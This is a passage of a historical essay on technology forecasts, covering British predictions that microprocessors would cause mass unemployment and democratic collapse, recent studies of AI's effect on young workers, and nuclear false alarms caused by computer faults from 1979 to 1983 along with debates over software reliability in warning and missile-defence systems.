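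Some of the experts behind these numbers had studied machines and others had studied imports, but people who read the numbers side by side in the newspapers could easily think that the experts had independently found the same effect of the microprocessor. Boyer and Petit (1982), in *Forecasting the Impact of Technical Change on Employment*, found that forecasters used two methods that were only slightly connected. Thornton and Wheelock (1980), in *Technology and Employment*, noted that predictions ranged from job creation to lasting mass unemployment, and that many forecasters seemed unaware of basic historical trends in the labour market.

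Economists in the Central Policy Review Staff, the government's think tank, replied that the pessimists had underestimated new markets. One of them, Carolyn Hayman, expected service industries to go on absorbing people who lost their jobs. Harman thought this was the least likely prospect, because he expected the new machines to spread fastest in banks, shops and offices. He cited George Ray of the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, who thought services could lose 1.25 million jobs in twelve years, but they gained more than two million.

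Ministers declined to forecast unemployment. According to Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament, a Treasury minister said in June 1978 that the relationship between output and employment had been so erratic that any forecast would have an "enormous margin of error". The following March, an MP asked whether the Department of Employment had evidence that unemployment would pass two million within ten years. John Golding, the minister, answered that it knew of "plenty of predictions but no evidence" (Hansard, 1979). Unemployment passed two million seventeen months later, in August 1980.

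Optimists could also be wrong. In December 1982, according to Hansard (1982), the University of Warwick's Institute for Employment Research suggested that there might be a million more jobs by the end of the decade; the actual increase was about three million. In the same year, the inventor Clive Sinclair, who sold cheap home computers, predicted that Britain would have ten million unemployed by 2000. He welcomed this because he thought factory work was bad for the human spirit, and said Western civilisation might be "just about to flower".

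| Forecast | Date it was for | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASTMS: 3.8 million unemployed | 1985 | About 3.0 million |
| Cambridge Economic Policy Group: approaching 5 million unemployed | 1988 | About 2.3 million |
| Warwick: 1 million more jobs | 1990 | About 3 million more |
| ASTMS: 5.2 million unemployed | 1991 | About 2.4 million |
| Sinclair: 10 million unemployed | 2000 | About 1.1 million claiming benefit |

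### From the dole queue to disorder

Writers could forecast four million unemployed without expecting society to break down. In *The Collapse of Work* (1979), Clive Jenkins, the general secretary of ASTMS, and Barrie Sherman, one of its researchers, wrote of a "jobs holocaust", yet they wanted Britain to get the new technology early. They thought that a country without it would lose its jobs to foreign competitors anyway. They expected a leisure society in which most people would be out of work most of the time, and which would have to find another way to pay them. In *Chippy*, a review of the book for the *Spectator*, Paterson (1979) remarked that Jenkins was mellowing and that his vision of the future was "no longer apocalyptic".

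In a talk at the University of Sussex on 1 November 1979, Lord Avebury, a former Liberal MP, warned that Britain might divide into a small elite of professionals and managers who used microelectronics and a mass of people to whom it meant only "Big Brother and the dole queue". The skilled and semi-skilled jobs between the two groups would have virtually disappeared. He called this a prescription for extreme social unrest and perhaps disintegration.

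Avebury feared a change in the makeup of the workforce more than a rise in unemployment, and part of that fear came true. In "Lousy and Lovely Jobs" (2007), the economists Maarten Goos and Alan Manning found that between the 1970s and the end of the century Britain gained jobs at the top and bottom of the pay scale and lost them in the middle. They thought computers were a likely reason, since routine clerical and factory work was the easiest to program and often paid middling wages. But the decline in middle-paying jobs took decades, and a great many people still hold them.

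Some Conservatives saw the same danger but thought it depended on how firms used chips. *Cashing in on the Chips*, Computer Weekly's reprint of a May 1979 pamphlet, called the threat to jobs a "non-problem" compared with Britain's failure to retrain people. It predicted that three to five million workers would have to learn completely new skills within a decade. British firms would need these workers if they used chips to offer better products and longer opening hours. But if firms used chips only to provide the same mediocre service more cheaply, the pamphlet predicted mass unemployment on a scale unseen since the 1880s and a risk of "bloodshed, revolution and the '1984 state'".

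### Parslow's argument

Parslow believed that firms would mostly do the second. He outlined his case in the abstracts of two papers that followed the one in Nashville: *Can democracy survive technology?* (Parslow, 1981) and *The increasing threat from technology* (Parslow, 1984).

He held that firms buy computers and other new technology mainly to cut costs, largely wages, so the first effect is that people lose their jobs. New technology also usually improves quality and speed, and sometimes lets people do things they could not do before, such as travel in space. He granted that cheaper goods can later increase sales and that new industries can appear, so he did not claim that the job losses would be permanent. His argument depends on the delay before that recovery, during which he thought the state would break down.

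Parslow predicted that by the end of 1983 unemployment would be so high that law and order would collapse. The government would then have "no choice" but to use the means of control that technology had already given it, and would suppress democratic freedom. In his account, computers would both create the crisis and supply the tools the government would use to end it. His Brunel colleague George had feared what people could do with large databanks but had not shown why a democracy would turn into a dictatorship. Parslow's explanation was that a government facing riots it could not contain would use whatever means it had.

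He predicted a police state in which the electricity still worked and most of the population was alive. This could fairly be called the "destruction of western civilization" only if democratic freedom is essential to that civilisation, as he evidently believed.

The argument is weak where it says the government would have "no choice" but repression. A government with four million unemployed can also pay them benefits, create jobs, retrain them or change the policy that put them out of work. The Triple Revolution memorandum had warned of much the same unemployment and concluded that the state should guarantee everyone an income. The two abstracts give no reason why a British government would find repression easier than any of these alternatives.

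### His critics, and smoking

In 1983 the ACM's newsletter *Computers and Society* printed *Computers and democracy: a critique of Parslow* (Berghel and Sallach, 1983). Berghel and Sallach were probably the critics Parslow answered the next year. He complained that the criticism resembled "some medieval discourse" because it tried to refute his conclusions by showing that the arguments for them were not logically rigorous. He wrote that causality was notoriously hard to prove, and that people had for some time been able to avoid concluding that smoking caused cancer. He also said that his predictions had come true and that governments had ignored them.

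The comparison with smoking does not help Parslow's case. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill followed tens of thousands of British doctors and found that smokers died of lung cancer far more often than non-smokers, and that the risk rose with the number of cigarettes they smoked. Parslow had only one rising number from one country, and to make a similar case he would have needed to compare industries or countries that used many computers with others that used few.

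Such a comparison was possible at the time, and it counts against his claim. Japan had more industrial robots than any other country in 1983, and its unemployment rate was under 3 per cent. In the United States, unemployment reached 10.8 per cent at the end of 1982, then fell quickly while personal computers were spreading through offices.

His critics would have had a point even if the number had been exactly right, because a correct forecast does not prove the explanation behind it. The Cambridge group also expected unemployment to rise steeply but blamed imports, so four million unemployed in 1983 would have supported both theories equally.

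### "Uncannily accurate"

Parslow quoted a forecast of 4.1 million unemployed in Britain by the end of 1983, "a rate of 1 in 6". These figures imply a labour force of 24.6 million, close to the base that British officials used. He dated the predictions to 1978, but the abstract does not name the forecasters. Their forecast was steeper than the ASTMS forecast of 3.8 million two years later.

In December 1983 the official unemployment count was just under 3.1 million, or about one worker in eight. This was a million, or a quarter, below the forecast.

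Changes to the count had meanwhile made unemployment look lower. Until October 1982 officials counted people who had registered for work at a Jobcentre or careers office, whether or not they received benefit. After that they counted only people claiming benefit, largely from computer records. This excluded people who wanted a job but had no right to benefit, including many married women. The Department of Employment estimated that the new method lowered the count by about 190,000. In 1983 the government also stopped requiring many men over 60 to sign on, which removed roughly another 160,000.

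Adding both groups back gives about 3.4 million, or one in seven, which is still almost 700,000 short of the forecast. The forecast looks less accurate if one compares only the increase. It implied a rise of 2.6 million from 1.5 million in early 1978, but the official count rose by 1.6 million, or by more than 1.9 million on the old basis.

Parslow may have had a wider definition in mind. Trade unionists argued that real unemployment was over four million, counting people on government training and work schemes and those who had given up looking. That is a reasonable measure, but it differs from the count that people were forecasting in 1978. The government's household survey, which counts people without work who say they are looking for it, whether or not they can claim benefit, also found about three million unemployed in 1983.

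It was therefore wrong to call Parslow's forecast "uncannily accurate". Glyn's straight-line projection was closer, since a rise of 250,000 a year from early 1978 gives about 2.9 million at the end of 1983. Parslow was still much closer than the government. As late as April 1980, according to the newspaper report *Britain slides towards 2 million unemployed*, the government expected 1.8 million unemployed by January 1981. The count that month was 2.4 million.

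### Recession or computers

Unemployment was about 1.55 million in April 1980. By October 1981 it was nearly three million, according to The Press' *Gloomy U.K. outlook* (1981). Firms could hardly have installed enough new machines and reorganised enough work in eighteen months to nearly double the number of unemployed, but they can easily dismiss that many people when customers stop buying.

Demand for British manufactured goods had fallen. Oil prices more than doubled after the Iranian revolution. In November 1979 the new Conservative government raised interest rates to 17 per cent to bring down inflation. High rates and North Sea oil pushed up the pound, which made British exports expensive and imports cheap. Manufacturing output fell by about a seventh between 1979 and 1981.

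The fall in output is the best evidence against Parslow's account of these two years. A firm that replaces workers with computers produces as much as before, or more, with fewer people. In a recession, production and employment fall together, as they did in 1980 and 1981. The economists Richard Layard and Stephen Nickell tried to measure how much each cause had contributed to the rise in British unemployment, and attributed most of the increase up to 1983 to weak demand. According to a paper for UNIDO, the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, there was "little or no doubt" that microelectronics had not caused the recession or the unemployment, although technical change was one factor among many.

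The Policy Studies Institute in London asked British manufacturers how many jobs they had lost by using microelectronics, and estimated a net loss of about 34,000 between 1981 and 1983, around 5 per cent of all manufacturing jobs lost in that period. Managers may have understated the number, and the survey left out offices, where Harman and others expected the worst losses. It also could not count jobs at firms that closed because a foreign competitor had better machines. But even if the true number was several times higher, computers were a minor cause of the job losses.

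Parslow has a better case from 1982 on. Output recovered, yet unemployment went on rising until 1986, so factories were producing more with fewer people. New machines probably contributed, together with tougher management, weaker unions and the closure of the least efficient plants. People who had been out of work for years also became less likely to find any. *Structural Shifts in UK Unemployment 1980-2002* (Baddeley, 2005) attributes rising and persistent unemployment since the 1980s to computerisation, along with financial deregulation. But unemployment fell by about half between 1986 and 1990, and after another recession it fell again from 1993 until it was below its 1980 level, even though computers spread faster in those years than they had in Parslow's.

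### The riots of 1981

Disorder came two years earlier than predicted. In April 1981 people in Brixton, in south London, fought the police for three days, and in July riots followed in Toxteth in Liverpool, Moss Side in Manchester and many other places. In Toxteth the police used CS gas against a crowd for the first time in mainland Britain. The riots gave anyone reading Parslow that summer reason to take him seriously.

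Unemployment was part of the cause of the 1981 Brixton riot. Lord Scarman, the judge who conducted the official inquiry, reported that about 13 per cent of people in Brixton were out of work, and by one estimate more than half of black men under 19. But he found that the riot was an outburst of anger against the police. In the week before it, plain-clothes officers had stopped nearly a thousand people in the area in an operation called Swamp 81. Scarman also described bad housing and racial discrimination, which had existed before microprocessors.

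Unemployment was higher in 1982, 1983 and 1984 than in the summer of 1981, yet there was no rioting on the same scale until the autumn of 1985, which suggests that unemployment alone did not cause the riots. In 1985 the trouble again began with encounters between the police and black residents. The figures for recorded crime fit Parslow's warning slightly better. Recorded crime rose by about a quarter between 1979 and 1983, and economists have often found that theft increases when jobs are scarce, but an increase in burglary is far less serious than a collapse of law and order.

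The government responded to the riots in ways that Parslow's argument left out. It sent a cabinet minister, Michael Heseltine, to Liverpool with money for rebuilding, expanded training for school leavers, and bought the police better shields and helmets. In June 1983, six months before his deadline, it held an ordinary general election and won.

The closest Britain came to his last step was the miners' strike of 1984 and 1985, although the miners had jobs and were striking to keep them. Police set up roadblocks to turn back pickets, in one case more than a hundred miles from the mines, and made over 11,000 arrests. Civil liberties groups protested, with good reason. The police had shared a national computer since 1974 and could use it to check a car's owner, but they relied mainly on thousands of officers on the roads.

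Parslow could have tested his threshold of one in six against the past. In 1932 more than a fifth of insured British workers were unemployed, and parliamentary government survived. Germany also had unemployment that high, and its parliamentary government collapsed. So the level of unemployment evidently does not decide whether such a government survives. In 2013 about 26 per cent of the workforce in Spain and 27 per cent in Greece had no job. Both countries had large protests and new parties, some of them ugly, and both are still democracies.

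### Why lower costs can create work

Long before the microprocessor, economists had responded to the general fear that machines would cause unemployment. They argued that when a machine makes something cheaper, people buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and either way someone has to be employed to supply what they buy. Mabry and Sharplin (1986), in *Does More Technology Create Unemployment?*, complained that every generation revived these fears and had to hear the same explanations again.

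Allan Borodin and C. C. Gotlieb, computer scientists at the University of Toronto, were more cautious. In a 1972 review of the research, published in the ACM's main journal, they set out the arguments for different viewpoints. They found that even studies within a single discipline often contradicted one another, and that political views influenced the conclusions. Their caution was justified, because whether the standard reply works depends on quantities that differ from case to case.

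Suppose a machine lets a firm make each unit with 10 per cent less labour, wages are half the firm's costs, and it passes the whole saving on to customers. The price falls by 5 per cent. To keep everyone employed, the firm must sell about 11 per cent more, since 0.9 × 1.11 is roughly 1. Sales must therefore rise by more than twice the percentage fall in price. Some goods meet this condition when they are new and expensive, but few do once most households own them.

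Japanese television makers did not increase sales enough to keep all their workers. Between 1972 and 1976 they raised production from 8.4 to 10.5 million sets a year while their workforce fell from 48,000 to 25,000. Annual output per worker rose from 175 sets to 420. To employ the original 48,000 people at the new rate, the industry would have had to sell some 20 million sets a year. Jenkins and Sherman used this case to show what they expected to happen in Britain. But unemployment in Japan remained at about 2 per cent, so most of those who left or were never hired must have found something else to do. Higher productivity can therefore reduce jobs in one industry without causing mass unemployment across the country.

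The effect of automation on bank tellers' jobs changed over time. The economist James Bessen found that cash machines cut the number of tellers an American city branch needed from about 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Because branches became cheaper to run, banks opened over 40 per cent more of them, and the total number of tellers held steady. Since about 2010, customers have switched to banking on their phones, banks have closed branches, and the number of tellers has fallen sharply.

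Parslow accepted that new work would come eventually, so his case depends mainly on how long it would take. If computers remove a share *d* of jobs each year, and each person who loses one needs *T* years to find another, about *d* × *T* of the workforce is unemployed for this reason at any time. At 2 per cent a year, a delay of six months adds one percentage point to unemployment, and a delay of five years adds ten. British unemployment was 5.9 per cent at the end of 1977. His forecast of one in six, or 16.7 per cent, therefore implied that computers would destroy nearly 2 per cent of all jobs each year for almost six years, with hardly anyone finding new work in the meantime.

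Two per cent is small compared with normal movement in the labour market. The Conservative pamphlet of 1979 put the number of people who changed jobs in Britain at 400,000 a month, or nearly five million a year, which is ten times as many. But the pamphlet recognised that this was less reassuring than it sounds, because most of them moved from one building site to the next, or one bank to another. It doubted that any unemployed steelworker would want to move 100 miles to become a nurse in a mental hospital, and noted that council tenants could hardly move at all without losing their homes. For such people *T* can be the rest of their working lives. Harman made the same point with the example of the 200,000 hand-loom weavers whom the power loom ruined in the early nineteenth century, while the economy as a whole was growing.

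New jobs also depend on demand. Harman argued that workers whose wages were held down could not afford the new gadgets, that firms were not investing and that world trade was growing too slowly. This was a fair description of 1979, but he was wrong to treat it as permanent. If the savings from a machine go mainly to people who do not spend them, or who spend them on goods made abroad, the new jobs may not appear at home.

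Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later compared American districts between 1990 and 2007 and found that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the share of adults in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 per cent. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries over nearly the same period and found that robots raised productivity without a significant effect on total employment, but reduced the share of work done by the least skilled. Both results can be true because a district that loses a car plant can suffer for years while new jobs appear elsewhere in the country. In Britain about 25 million people had work in 1978, and about 34 million did in 2025.

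The new jobs went to people rather than to more machines partly because the machines were limited. Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, two American economists who looked back at the Triple Revolution memorandum, argued that its signers had missed this. The New Statesman reported that Levy and Murnane described computers as fast, accurate and fairly rigid, and human brains as slower and more prone to mistakes but very flexible. When a computer took over the routine part of a job, people moved to the part that needed judgement or conversation. This explains the record since 1964 rather well, but it is less reassuring if computers become flexible too, because a machine that can do the old job and learn the new one leaves people with no obvious work to move to.

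### Young workers and artificial intelligence

Programs that write, converse and produce computer code are the first real test of that exception. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University published a study of American payroll records covering millions of workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work such programs could do. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen. The drop among young workers remained when the study compared workers within the same firm, so poor results at firms with many exposed jobs could not fully explain it.

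In an update of August 2026 they put the gap at 19 per cent, but found no widespread displacement of workers.

A gap of this kind is relative, so it can sound worse than it is. If employment grew by 10 per cent in the comparison group and fell by 11 per cent in the exposed group, the gap would be 19 per cent. The cause is also disputable. Technology companies hired far too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Comparing workers within the same firm only partly solves this problem, because a firm that wants to save money may stop hiring junior programmers first, whatever software it uses.

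Other researchers looked for an effect in the first years and did not find one. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records. Many of the workers used chatbots, often with their employers' encouragement, but by the end of 2024 their earnings and hours had not changed measurably. Researchers at Yale and the Brookings Institution reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was not changing much faster than it had when earlier computer technologies spread. Both studies end before the agents of 2026 were in use, and an average over all ages could hide a fall among young workers.

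The Stanford result fits the first half of Parslow's argument better than anything that happened in 1983. Employers seem to be saving on wages before any new industry has appeared for the people they don't hire. They appear to do this mostly by leaving junior posts unfilled, which causes no redundancies and attracts little attention. So far this affects one age group in some occupations, too few people to change national unemployment much. The effect on them may still last, because someone who cannot get a first job as a programmer at 23 has no experience to offer at 30.

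## Nuclear war by computer error, 1979 to 1988

A nuclear war that began with a false alarm would leave half an hour, and possibly much less, to reconsider, whereas a government has months to change its policy as unemployment rises. Pickering had described a war started by a false alarm in 1958, when much of the equipment he had in mind did not yet exist. By 1979 that equipment existed, and by 1983 both American and Soviet computers had given false warnings of attack.

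### From the sensor to the president

Two American senators investigated the false alarms in their own country. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described the path a warning took:

1. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor soon after launch.
2. Ground radars pick up the missile itself some minutes later. The two kinds of sensor rely on different physics, so the same accident is unlikely to fool both.
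3. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado, analyse the data and send the results to three other command posts. These are the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, the military command centre in the Pentagon, and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and the main radar watching for submarine missiles also report to all four posts directly.
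4. Duty officers at the four posts compare what they see in a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander thinks there may be a threat, a "threat assessment conference" brings in more senior people, who can order precautions. A "missile attack conference" brings in the president, who alone can order a launch.

An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to arrive. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning and older radars about 15. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in ten minutes or less, and the radars built in the 1960s to detect such missiles gave three to seven minutes' warning. Officers also needed time to confer, and missile crews needed time to receive and carry out an order. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president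 would have three to seven minutes to decide. His military assistant, William Odom, once took an early-morning call about a submarine missile off Oregon, which was a false alarm. In the Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, Odom recalls wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

A country that plans to ride out an attack can survive a false alarm by waiting, because after half an hour no warheads have arrived and everybody knows that the computer made an error. Under launch on warning, the country fires its missiles unless somebody proves the alarm false before the deadline.

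Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, explained why governments were still tempted to launch their missiles on warning of an attack. Missiles had become accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their underground silos. The older American Titan II typically missed by about 1,300 metres, and the newer Minuteman III by about 280. Each side could therefore fear losing its land-based missiles unless it fired them before they were hit. The United States had less reason to fire early, because its submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate the next day. The Soviet Union kept a larger share of its warheads on land. From 1983 it also faced American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could reach Soviet territory in 12 minutes or less.

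Neither government announced that it would launch on warning or gave up the ability to do so. A commander of SAC told Congress that launching on warning was an option "we have and must maintain", because the enemy could never be certain that it would not be used. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, testified that American forces were in practice geared to it, whatever the official doctrine. The Soviet defence minister denied in 1983 that his country was adopting it, but the Pentagon believed that Soviet crews practised launching against the clock. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, called launch on warning "technically viable" in 1969, according to Science for the People's *Launch On Warning*, but he feared what a false alarm would do.

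The Canadian Pugwash Group later proposed that nobody should launch before a warhead has exploded. This would remove the danger from false alarms, but a real attack might then destroy the silos, and perhaps also the people and telephone lines needed to order a reply.

### The simulated attack, November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed on the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter: a test scenario had got into the live warning display. The scenario was designed to look like an attack, so NORAD's staff could not tell at first that it was false, and they began the procedures for a real one. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

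Within a minute of the alarm, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. The conference dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes. By then ten fighters had taken off. The aircraft from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war also took off at some point, without him aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated.

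Newspapers reported that somebody had caused the false alarm by loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because engineers were testing software on NORAD's computers and the simulated attack somehow passed from the test to the main display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the fault. His staff had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request was refused for lack of funds.

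The best-known story about the false alarm of November 1979 probably describes the one in June 1980. Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. The hour and the figures fit June better, since the November alarm happened in mid-morning, Washington time, although the exercise tape in Gates's story does come from November.

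Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, read about the alarm and wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply was insulting. He told the secretary of state that such alarms were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

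### The faulty chip, June 1980

Brown had to write to Carter again seven months later. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) covers three alarms, the first of which lasted six seconds on 28 May. The second began at 2.26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June:

| Minutes from the start | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
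| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 |
| Soon after | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which have already landed |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

The officers in the Pentagon were in a good position to judge the report that 220 missiles had landed. When asked, NORAD said it saw nothing. The sensors detected nothing, the numbers kept changing, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The officers told Hart and Goldwater that all the posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, but standing down took much longer. Borning, who had only public sources, put the alert at three minutes and 12 seconds, but in Brown's account it lasted longer than a missile's flight from the Soviet Union.

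The duty officer in the Pentagon called the threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But under standing procedures, calling such a conference was also the signal for the Pacific Command to get its airborne command post ready. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, and stayed up for several hours.

The cause was a chip in the minicomputer that put NORAD's results into messages for the other posts. To test the lines, NORAD sent messages all day in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, it replaced some zeros with twos. The messages had no check digits, which would have let the receiving computer detect the change. NORAD's own screen stayed correct because it got its data by another route, and nobody there could see what the minicomputer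 was sending.

Engineers then added a program to catch a repeat, and NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the fault recurred, the program missed it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD switched to its backup computer. Over the following months, NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack, added check digits, and set up a display of its own outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, NORAD's data had to be compared with the sensors' data before the bombers were alerted. The separate test centre that had been too expensive in 1979 opened in September 1980.

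Investigators blamed the 46-cent chip. It "simply wore out", according to a later Pentagon document cited in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* But Brown wrote to Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The chip's failure explains only why the zeros changed. People had designed a message in which one wrong digit meant war, and had sent it without checking it for errors. In November Brown had been able to blame test procedures, but in June he wrote that the alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers.

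### The Soviet alarm, September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He said later that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he did not trust the satellites, which were new. He made his report some minutes before Soviet radars could have confirmed an attack, and the radars then detected no missiles.

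The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for rocket flames. They watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against the blackness of space. The system had worked as designed that night, but its designers had not allowed for the way the sun, the clouds and one satellite lined up.

Soviet files on the alarm remain closed, so most of the story comes from Petrov and from a retired general who described it in the 1990s. Petrov did not control any missiles, and several officers and the political leadership stood between him and a launch. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* therefore probably overstates the danger when it says Russia was poised for a few moments to launch a full-scale attack. But Soviet leaders were unusually nervous. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, and in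 November a NATO exercise rehearsing the release of nuclear weapons alarmed Moscow further. A board of presidential advisers later concluded that the United States may have inadvertently put relations "on a hair trigger" that autumn, according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer and Soviet War Scare, 1983* (2015).

Secrecy also affected the debate in the West. In an article published more than three years after the Petrov false alarm, Borning said he had been unable to find out whether Soviet warning systems had suffered similar failures.

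### How many alarms there were

Hart and Goldwater published separate official counts of routine and serious events for the 18 months to the end of June 1980.

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

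The first row averages nearly seven conferences a day, a figure that writers could quote if they wanted to alarm their readers. But these conferences were mostly about heat sources that resembled a rocket, harmless launches, or engineers moving a sensor. The second row averages about two possible threats a week. Only the events in the third row worried senior officers, and they happened about once every four and a half months.

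The four threat assessments had different causes. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon registered a falling piece of an old rocket as a submarine missile. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine for training, and one seemed to be heading somewhere unusual. Computers caused only the other two, in November 1979 and June 1980. The alarm of 6 June got no further than a missile display conference but still sent the bomber crews running, so the table's ranking doesn't perfectly match what the alarms set off. NORAD kept no record of false messages from its own computers before June 1980. Its spokesmen thought there were two or three a year.

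### Why a correct program can still be wrong

Programmers asked whether better programming would solve the problem. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher at Xerox and Stanford, told a congress of physicians against nuclear war in Budapest that it would not. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the new warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected from the moon, which had risen over Norway. Khrushchev was in New York at the time, which helped the officers to doubt the report.

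Smith asked whether verification would have prevented the false alarm at Thule. A proof compares a program with its specification, and the specification rests on a model, which is a simplified picture of the world. The model at Thule included missiles but not the moon, so a program could have followed its specification perfectly and still reported an attack. Smith argued that logicians have an exact theory of how programs relate to models, but nobody has one of how models relate to the world. He thought "verification" was the wrong name for a method that shows only that two descriptions agree.

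Rosenberg had made a similar criticism of verification five years earlier, and Smith explained why it applies to every computer. A model must leave things out to be usable, but a computer acts on the real world, including the parts its model omits. He gave the example of traffic lights that respond to the metal in a car but fail to respond to a bicycle.

Bridges and airliners also depend on simplified models, yet people trust their lives to them. This works because engineers discover what a model left out once the thing they built is in use, and then fix the design. Within days of switching on the radar, the operators at Thule learned that it picked up echoes from the moon. Smith accepted that people learn this way, provided small mistakes are tolerable. Borning pointed out that a warning system gets plenty of practice in peacetime but almost none in a crisis, when both sides are on alert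 and reacting to each other. Testing it under those conditions would mean creating a real crisis.

Borning also doubted that repairs would steadily remove the errors. He quoted an estimate that each fix has a 20 to 50 per cent chance of introducing a new error. At those rates, clearing 100 errors takes 125 to 200 fixes, because the new errors need fixing too, and some of them will be in places nobody has tested. Backup equipment also adds faults of its own. The first space shuttle carried four identical computers and a fifth with different software, and a timing fault between them stopped its first launch. An earlier repair had introduced the fault, which had a one in 67 chance of appearing each time the crew switched the system on.

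Borning criticised experts who calculated only what was easy to calculate. The physicist Richard Garwin had proposed a system that would launch about 50 missiles on warning from satellites alone. The missiles would stay unarmed until they received a coded signal in flight. Garwin showed that random electrical noise would practically never produce the right code. Borning accepted the calculation but thought it misleading, because noise was the least of the dangers. The plan dropped the second kind of sensor, and the Soviet Union would see the missiles coming with no way to tell that they were unarmed.

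### Parnas and missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the newspapers called Star Wars. Computers would have to run it, because an attack on a missile during the first stage of its flight had to begin within about 90 seconds of launch. A study team for the Pentagon estimated that the software would need six to ten million lines of code, at a time when researchers could prove the correctness of programs a few hundred lines long.

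David Parnas, a well-known software engineer who had long advised the Navy, joined a panel on the computing problem and resigned from it on 28 June 1985. He gave up $1,000 a day, according to Mohr (1985), in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*. With his letter he sent eight short essays, later published as a journal article. In them Parnas, in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, argued roughly as follows:

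- A bridge that is slightly weaker than planned is usually still safe, because small changes have small effects. In software one wrong character can change everything, so engineers cannot rely on a safety margin.
- The programmers would have to write for targets and decoys whose behaviour the enemy chose and kept secret.
- Nobody could test the system realistically before the war in which it was needed, and that war would be over before anyone could correct a mistake.
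- Better programming languages, artificial intelligence and verification would help a little, but none of them removed these difficulties.

Parnas wanted only enough confidence in the system for a government to depend on it, but his opponents held that he was asking for perfection. Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel, and Charles Seitz defended the project against Parnas and Weizenbaum that October in a debate at MIT, which Bowyer (2002) later turned into teaching material. The defenders wanted many battle stations that could operate independently, so that if one failed, the others would keep working. Parnas replied that each station would still have to do the whole job, and that the stations would also affect one another, for instance when debris from one station's target confused another's sensors.

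Parnas's case bears less directly on nuclear war by computer error than Smith's, because a shield that fails does not start a war. But Borning wrote that a false alarm could switch the shield on, and the other side might mistake the result for the start of an attack. The director of the project suggested giving computers control of important parts only during a crisis, which Borning pointed out was the worst time for an accident.

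The government never built the shield Reagan described, so nobody knows whether its software would have worked. The United States now has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, intended to stop a few missiles from a country like North Korea. In tests planned in advance, they have hit their targets little more than half the time. In 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger system, and Parnas's third objection applies equally to it.

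### Putting a number on it

The political scientist Michael Wallace and his colleagues Brian Crissey and Linn Sennott tried to estimate the danger in "Accidental Nuclear War: A Risk Assessment", published in the *Journal of Peace Research* in 1986. They assumed that false alarms arrive at random and that officers need some time to resolve each one. An alarm becomes dangerous when it lasts longer than the time available for a decision, above all during a crisis. The approach is sensible because it takes account of decision time, which launch on warning shortens.

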